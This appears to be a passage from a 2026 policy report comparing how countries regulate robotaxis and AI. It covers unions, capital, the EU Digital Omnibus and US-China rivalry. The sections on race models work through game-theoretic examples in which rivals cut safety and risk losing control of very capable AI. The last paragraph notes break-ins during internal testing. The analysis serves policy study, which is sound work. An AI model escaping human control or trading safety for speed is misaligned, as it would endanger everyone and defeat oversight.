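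China paused every company's growth with little explanation, whereas California punished one company and explained why. A Wuhan transport official said in April that the findings would be made public. By September, Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), so competitors and foreign regulators could learn only from rumour. The Chinese response did produce the country's first mandatory safety standard for highly automated cars, which the industry ministry announced in August. It requires simulations, track tests and road trials before deployment, according to Cheng Yu's *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026), and takes effect next July. The draft had required cars to handle a lost connection without remote help.

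The two cases differ in kind, so the reactions are not a clean test of the two systems. A closer match to Wuhan is the power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked streets. Waymo paused its service and resumed it about a day later, and the state left its permits in place. The cause was outside the company and fairly plain, but a day is still far shorter than seven months.

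Both stoppages also show that cars sharing software and a network can all fail in the same minute, a risk that crash rates leave out. A rate per mile describes the risk from human drivers well because they fail one at a time. China's transport ministry allows one remote assistant for every three driverless taxis, which is ample if cars need help at different times, but the assistants can't help if the cars all lose contact together. A fleet could have an excellent record per mile and still block a city's ambulances one evening a year. No country in this comparison publishes a measure of that risk.

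### Drivers and their unions

Taxi drivers have much less power to stop robotaxis than dockers had to stop cranes. Robotaxis do not need their labour, and when taxi drivers strike, customers switch to robotaxis. Drivers have therefore exerted their influence through politics.

Union opposition has worked best where the law already forbids driverless cars. New York requires a person in the driver's seat. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxis outside New York City, but she dropped the plan the next month after transport unions opposed it and too few legislators supported it. The unions only had to prevent a new law. In California, agencies already had the power to issue permits, so opponents had to get the law changed. The Teamsters union persuaded legislators to require a human in heavy driverless lorries, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2023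 and a similar one in 2024. The default rule again affected the outcome, even though the two states have the same labour law and the same governing party.

Wuhan's taxi drivers have no independent union and no vote on robotaxi permits. In 2024 they and other residents protested against Apollo Go, and regulators froze new permits nationally from late that year until early 2025 to calm the public, according to Bloomberg's report on a later freeze. The drivers won a delay of several months but no promise of compensation or retraining, while the East Coast dockworkers won far more in a written contract.

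Robotaxis cause less conflict in Japan because taxi drivers are scarce. The number of drivers fell by about a fifth between 2019 and 2023. Nihon Kotsu, a large taxi company that might have lobbied against Waymo, is its partner in Tokyo and expects to manage its cars.

### Separating the rules from everything else

The countries with large robotaxi fleets are also home to the developers. Waymo began as a Google project in California in 2009, and Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide did their early testing in Chinese cities. Hall and Soskice's division between liberal and coordinated market economies does not explain this pattern. Britain is a liberal economy like the United States, but it has waited along with Germany and Japan, which are coordinated economies. An American rule bars Chinese driving software from new cars starting with the 2027 model year, which stops the Chinese companies from competing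 in the largest foreign market.

Capital matters as much, because the robotaxi business has lost money for years. Waymo raised $16 billion in early 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in the autumn. Pony.ai had an operating loss of $68.7 million in the third quarter, on revenue of $44.6 million. Even a European start-up that had a permit on the first day of the German law would have needed investors willing to cover such losses.

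Robotaxi fares reflect local wages. Waymo provides 51,000 rides a day in California with about 2,100 cars, or about 24 per car. Pony.ai reported 23 a day for its newest model in Shenzhen, but each car earned only 338 yuan (about $50) a day. A Waymo ride in San Francisco cost about $20 on average in 2025, and at that price a car there takes in nearly ten times as much. Chinese companies can manage with less revenue because their cars are cheap, as is the labour to clean and charge them. Baidu put the cost of its latest car at 204,600 yuan (about $30,000). American fares cover expensive cars and a long wait for permits, which may be why Waymo put up with California's permit process when Texas required none.

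Differences in roads also make any comparison harder. Waymo chose the wide, dry streets around Phoenix for its first public service, so the nearly three years between that opening and its permit to charge for rides throughout San Francisco are partly due to how hard it is to drive there.

### Local permission, national law and the missing supplier

Once these other causes are set aside, there is fairly strong evidence that local permission lets a service start with a single willing state or city while others watch. San Francisco's hesitation did not delay Phoenix, and Wuhan opened its roads before Beijing had any mandatory standard. Expanding to more cities is slower under local permission, because a company has to build up customers, repair depots and official trust again in each one. Huxiu describes this as a funnel, with many cities testing robotaxis and few where a car covers its costs.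 Chinese cities also have less independence than they appear to, since problems in one city on one evening stopped permits in all of them.

The evidence that an early national law speeds deployment is weak, and clear rules do not create a working product. Texas had one of the clearest and most permissive laws in the world from 2017, but no company offered the public driverless rides there until Cruise came to Austin at the end of 2022. Germany's law came four years later and has had less effect so far.

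A place can also deploy robotaxis without a domestic developer, as Dubai has. It passed a law on driverless vehicles in 2023, two years after Germany, and its transport authority wants a quarter of all journeys to be driverless by 2030. By the third quarter of 2026, Baidu was running paid driverless rides there and had doubled its fleet. One authority both wants the service and issues the permits, which probably matters more than the wording of the law. Dubai also had less to learn about safety than the places where these companies started, because Baidu had already been driving in Wuhan for years.

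Germany and Britain will soon provide a better test. Baidu has been testing in London since July and aims to carry the public in 2027, and Waymo's plans include both countries. If a foreign company that already runs thousands of cars can go from its first German application to paid rides in a year, the 2021 law will have saved time, though only years after it passed. If the company needs as long as Waymo did in California, the approving authorities will be responsible for the delay, and Germany's lack of a company like Waymo will no longer explain it.

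## Whether international rivalry erases national differences

Baidu's robotaxis already carry paying passengers in Dubai, but the company is still testing them in London. When a government demands more proof of safety, a service and the investment that comes with it can start in another country instead. If every government feared this enough, each would relax its rules to keep up with the others. Works councils, second chambers and approval procedures might still exist, but they would make little difference to how companies use AI.

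The fear of falling behind is greatest for the most capable models, because the country that builds them first might gain a lasting military and economic lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that such a system is faster and easier to build without regard for safety, so those who ignore safety may finish first. Officials could then accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of the technology if falling behind a rival seemed worse.

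### A race between two countries

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this fear into a short mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between zero and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.9, its AI has a 90 per cent chance of working as intended and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

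The model also includes enmity, a number from 0 to 1 for how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's successful AI is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ / (number of teams × enmity), or full safety if that figure exceeds 1. The model fixes the value of winning, so a bigger prize can only be represented as greater enmity, which widens the gap between winning and losing.

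Suppose two countries race, µ is 0.9, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. Each values its own safe victory at 100 and its rival's at 50, so enmity is 0.5 and both choose a safety level of 0.9. If one cuts its safety level to 0.89, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51.1 per cent. Taking a victory from the rival is worth 0.9 × (100 − 50) = 45, so the extra chance of winning brings an expected gain of about 0.5. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, its risk of disaster rises by one percentage point, an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.5. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither country benefits from changing its safety level.

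Now suppose the prize doubles to 200. The same cut brings 1.5 and costs 1, so both countries keep cutting until they reach 0.6.

| Value of own victory | Value of rival's victory | Enmity | Safety level both choose | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0.4 | 1 | None |
| 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 200 | 50 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 200 | 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 50% |

Mild rivalry does no harm in this example, but caution falls quickly once the prize or the hostility passes a certain point. With victories worth 100 and 50, adding a third competitor would cut everyone's safety from 0.9 to 0.6, because each country would win less often and so have less to lose by taking risks.

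Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that disaster becomes more likely when countries know each other's capabilities. With a prize of 200 and a rival's victory worth 50, exact knowledge would raise the chance of disaster from 40 to about 60 per cent. A leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. Public rankings of AI models give developers some of this knowledge.

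### When fear of disaster stops the race

Enmity measures how bad a country thinks a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster, so it falls when the country comes to see a disaster as worse. Newer models disagree about how much this helps. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In this model, each country tries to maximize its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Pausing lowers that difference at once, while the danger from a poorly controlled system lies in the future, so both countries cut safety to the minimum.

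*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that self-interest can lead two countries to a moratorium when losing control of AI would do more harm than winning would do good. It assumes that a racing country's AI stays under control 85 per cent of the time. Suppose that winning is worth 100, that a rival's safe victory is worth 0, and that a pause makes the contest safe without cancelling it. Two evenly matched countries each win half the time if both race or both pause. If only one races, it wins 80 per cent of the time. The table gives the expected value for one country.

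| Cost of losing control | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 56 | 8 | 27.5 |
| 300 | 50 | 32 | −16 | −2.5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | −52 | −100 | −107.5 |

At a cost of 100, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with 27.5 each instead of the 50 they would get if both paused. At 1,000, pausing is always better. At 300, each country does best by copying the other, so a treaty would only have to convince each country that the other was pausing.

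*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race forever when the risk is low and stop when it is high. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain in this model, because firms that adjust their speed over time need to see whether the other side is keeping to an agreement. The apparent contradiction with Armstrong and colleagues arises because their teams decide only once and cannot make agreements.

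The answer therefore depends on how likely and how bad governments think a loss of control would be. Nobody has measured either, and officials who disagree about them can use the same model to defend opposite policies.

### Why ordinary deployment is a different contest

If a bank in Leeds adopts an AI system a year after a bank in Frankfurt, both end up with it, whereas race models assume that only one competitor wins. The Leeds bank loses a year of savings, but it may even gain from waiting, since it can buy a better version and avoid the Frankfurt bank's mistakes. This fits Ding's argument that spreading a technology brings larger gains than inventing it.

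Deployment also differs from Armstrong and colleagues' model in who is harmed. In the model, the winner's disaster ruins everyone. When a hospital uses faulty software, most of the victims are patients in the country that allowed it, and they can complain, sue or vote. A careless company can also lose its market, as Cruise did while Waymo kept expanding. But these pressures work only where people can see the harm.

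Governments compete for investment that can move, such as data centres and start-ups. Small countries have the strongest reason to undercut others with looser rules. If a country with 10 AI firms loosens a rule to attract 5 more, it accepts extra harm from its 10 existing firms, whereas a country with 200 accepts it from all 200 to attract the same 5. But large markets can also push towards stricter rules.

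### How strict rules spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules to countries that never adopted them. She argued in 2012, and later in a book, that it depends on several conditions. The market has to be too big for companies to abandon, and its regulators need the skill and the will to enforce strict rules. The rules also have to cover something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, and companies have to find it cheaper to make one product for the whole world than several. Apple, for example, put the charging socket that EU law required on the iPhones it sold everywhere.

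Under the last condition, duties on how developers build and test a model should spread more easily than duties on how an employer uses it. Suppose that testing a model to EU standards costs a developer 30, and that training a second, untested model for other markets would cost 200. The developer will sell the tested model everywhere. Suppose instead that EU law makes a hiring-software company provide a human review of each rejection, which costs 1 per customer per year. The company can switch the review off for its 100 customers outside the EU and save 100 a year.

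Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted in 2022 that parts of the AI Act would have a Brussels effect, and the record so far is mixed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies can also hold a product back from the EU. Apple kept its new AI features off iPhones there for about half a year, blaming an EU competition law, and released them unchanged elsewhere.

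### The older argument about globalisation

Hall and Soskice rejected the prediction, made by many writers in the 1990s, that global trade and finance would make every rich country liberal. Those writers reasoned that companies could move their money, so governments would have to cut taxes, weaken unions and make it easier to dismiss workers or lose investment. Hall and Soskice argued that German firms profited from German institutions, so some employers would defend those institutions, and that foreign competition could deepen the differences between countries.

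The political scientist Kathleen Thelen gave a more precise answer in *Varieties of Liberalization and the New Politics of Social Solidarity* (2014), which compares the United States, Germany, Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands. All five liberalised to some degree, but in different ways. The United States mostly deregulated, leaving workers with less collective protection. In Germany, unions and employers in manufacturing kept their own arrangements while low-paid and insecure jobs spread in services, a pattern Thelen calls dualisation. Denmark combined easy dismissal with generous retraining. Thelen argues that the differences depended on whose agreement was needed. German manufacturers and their unions could reach a deal that left out service workers, while Denmark's broader unions and larger state made such a deal harder.

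Germany's draft labour law of November 2026 resembles dualisation. Permanent employees would keep their works council's protection when employers introduce AI, while people on the new four-year contracts would bear much of the risk.

Lucio Baccaro and Chris Howell, who study industrial relations, object that this kind of comparison focuses too much on the form of institutions. They argue that European countries kept different institutions but moved in the same direction, towards more freedom for employers. A works council that still meets but wins less for workers each year would count as convergence. Their objection matters for AI policy because a country can pass a binding law that costs companies almost nothing.

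Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that forecasts of AI risk often extend current trends while leaving out organised opposition and the different choices that political systems make. People who expect a race may also cause one by acting on that expectation.

### Europe's Digital Omnibus

The best evidence that rivalry is reducing national differences comes from the EU, which had gone further than anyone in regulating AI by law. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending the AI Act, with the stated aim of making the EU more competitive and reducing the regulatory burden. Niestadt's briefing for the European Parliament, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), traces the idea to Mario Draghi's report on Europe's economy, which warned that excessive regulation could hold back EU companies "compared to other blocs".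 Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis said that Europe could not afford "to pay the price for failing to keep up", according to Mondaq's *The EU Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component, eases paperwork for medium-sized companies and takes machinery out of the full set of high-risk rules until the EU writes separate ones.

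Its backers also gave a practical reason. Companies were supposed to follow technical standards that did not yet exist, and some countries had not set up the authorities that would check compliance. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes a heavier burden than expected to these delays. *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), from the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, makes the same case. Businesses wanted more time, but small firms that answered the Commission's consultation asked for guidance and support tools rather than changes to the law, Niestadt reports.

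Consumer groups, trade unions and digital rights campaigners opposed the proposal, and two campaign groups called it "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". The Commission had not assessed the proposal's impact separately because it considered the changes technical. But if the changes would make Europe more competitive, as claimed, they were significant enough to deserve an assessment.

Parliament and the Council changed the proposal considerably. The Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to start once standards were complete, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates, but lawmakers made those dates fixed. The Commission had also wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems they had judged not to be high-risk, but lawmakers kept a simpler registration. They also kept a weaker version of the duty to train staff in using AI. Rivalry put the subject on the agenda, but the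 EU's many veto players decided how far the retreat went. The National Law Review warned companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause in European regulation.

### Washington and Beijing

American leaders invoke rivalry more openly. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for the United States and China to coordinate a slowdown. President Trump replied that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president (*Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). In November he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form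 of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement on the most capable AI systems. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

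China's government has also refused to slow down. On 14 September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the American debate "fear-mongering", and many in China saw the proposal as a US attempt to preserve its lead. On 2 December Gao Wen, who advises the government on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and that rules should make systems trustworthy without holding the technology back (Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Beijing does see dangers, and the minister of state security listed six risks of AI in an essay, including a threat to the political regime (Rao 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

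The pause example helps to explain the Chinese suspicion. Suppose the leading country would win 60 per cent of the time if both paused and 90 per cent if it raced alone, while the figures for the country behind are 40 and 70 per cent. If the other side pauses, the leader prefers to pause once the harm from losing control exceeds about 122. For the country behind, the threshold is about 186 because a pause preserves its disadvantage, so it could fear disaster as much as the leader does and still refuse to pause.

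At their September summit, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Within a week, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Talks could still help with the problem in the pause example, where each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do so. The two sides would need a way to check that the other was holding back, and neither government has announced one.

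### Competitiveness as a cause and as a justification

Leaders who already want lighter rules can make their opponents look naive by citing a foreign rival, so their speeches are weak evidence of their motives. If rivalry is the cause, we would expect a government to loosen its rules most where the rival competes, and to make other sacrifices to stay ahead. If rivalry is only a justification, the loosening would follow the wishes of domestic companies and voters, even where the rival is irrelevant.

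By this test, rivalry explains only part of American policy. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI in hiring and lending, but requiring employers there to check their software for bias gives Chinese companies little advantage. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell one of its most powerful AI chips to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Supporters said that such sales would keep China dependent on American technology, but a government that put staying ahead above everything else would probably not have allowed them. Trump also backed the dockworkers' union that won a ban on fully automated terminals, although China had been building such terminals for years. Rivalry more plausibly explains the resistance to federal rules on the most capable models, where Chinese developers do compete.

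In Europe the two explanations are easier to separate, because the Omnibus did several different things. Missing standards could have justified a delay even without competition from the United States and China, but they cannot explain why the Commission wanted to drop the duty to train staff. Dropping it accounted for €223 million of the €430 million a year that the Commission expected companies to save. Concern about competitiveness probably motivated that proposal. But the total savings come to less than one euro a year for each EU resident, far too little to close the gap with the American economy. Supporters could reply that the estimate leaves out products that companies never launched for fear of the rules, which nobody has counted.

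Rivalry seems to explain China's refusal to pause, since a country that is behind has more to lose from stopping. Yet the government accepts a disadvantage when the Party's control is at stake. It requires Chinese companies to test chatbots for politically unacceptable answers before launch, which takes time and money that American companies do not have to spend.

### Rules that governments added

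Several governments tightened their rules while using the same rhetoric about competition. The Omnibus itself bans AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. Member states added the ban in March 2026, after the outcry that winter over images generated by Grok. It has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers products designed to make such images, as well as general image generators that foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. Developers may find it cheapest to build those safeguards into their models for every country, which would be a Brussels effect.

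The Omnibus also widened the AI Office's supervision of the largest companies to cover many products that developers build on their own general-purpose models, as well as AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. The office's power to fine developers of general-purpose models took effect on schedule. The EU thus loosened the rules for a hiring tool but increased its oversight of the developers most involved in the race, most of them American.

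South Korea fits the convergence argument less well. Its government wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and adoption is rising quickly, yet it has also passed a binding law that both supports and regulates the industry. Baccaro and Howell's warning applies here, since the law's fines are too small to worry a large company. Other countries have kept different methods. Singapore, for example, relies on voluntary frameworks and rules for particular sectors (Chee, 2026, *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*).

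Britain's proposal for an international agreement on AI can be used as evidence for either side. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

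The proposal rejects the idea that countries can only race. But Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). A government that waits for others to commit before binding its own companies behaves much as the race models predict. The compact has no signed text, and the two countries whose agreement matters most have shown little interest in limits on development.

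### Workers, products and the most capable models

Rivalry has weakened worker protection the least. Labour law affects so many jobs outside the AI industry that a technology race gives few people a reason to rewrite it, and unions and employers' associations defend their own arrangements. German works councils must still consent to monitoring systems, while American workers without a union contract still have no equivalent right. Workers in the EU have lost some protection, because job applicants and employees must wait until December 2027 for the AI Act's safeguards against badly designed hiring and management software. German dismissal rules are also under pressure, but employers were asking for looser rules long before they could cite AI. This evidence fits Thelen's account well, because the same pressure has produced different bargains in different countries.

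Countries have not converged on light rules for product and public safety either. Governments have mostly delayed new duties and left older ones in force, so a medical device that uses AI still has to meet European device law in the years before 2028. China is adding a mandatory safety standard for driverless cars while promoting them, and the EU has banned a type of product that it allowed a year ago. Visible accidents create pressure for safety rules despite foreign competition. Rivalry weakens protections more where harm is hard to see, as in hiring and lending, because the companies that would pay for the checks are organised and the people wrongly rejected usually don't know they were.

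The argument that rivalry makes national rules converge is strongest for the most capable models. Countries have more to gain from them, a few companies in two countries lead, and one country's precautions cannot protect it from a disaster that starts in another. The United States relies on a voluntary agreement at the national level, and neither China's filing system nor the EU's AI Act clearly covers internal testing, the stage at which most of the 2026 break-ins happened. California, New York and the EU still have different rules on disclosure and reporting. But none of these places requires a developer to get permission before it trains or internally tests a dangerous model. Rivalry is probably one of the main reasons no government has been willing to impose that requirement alone.
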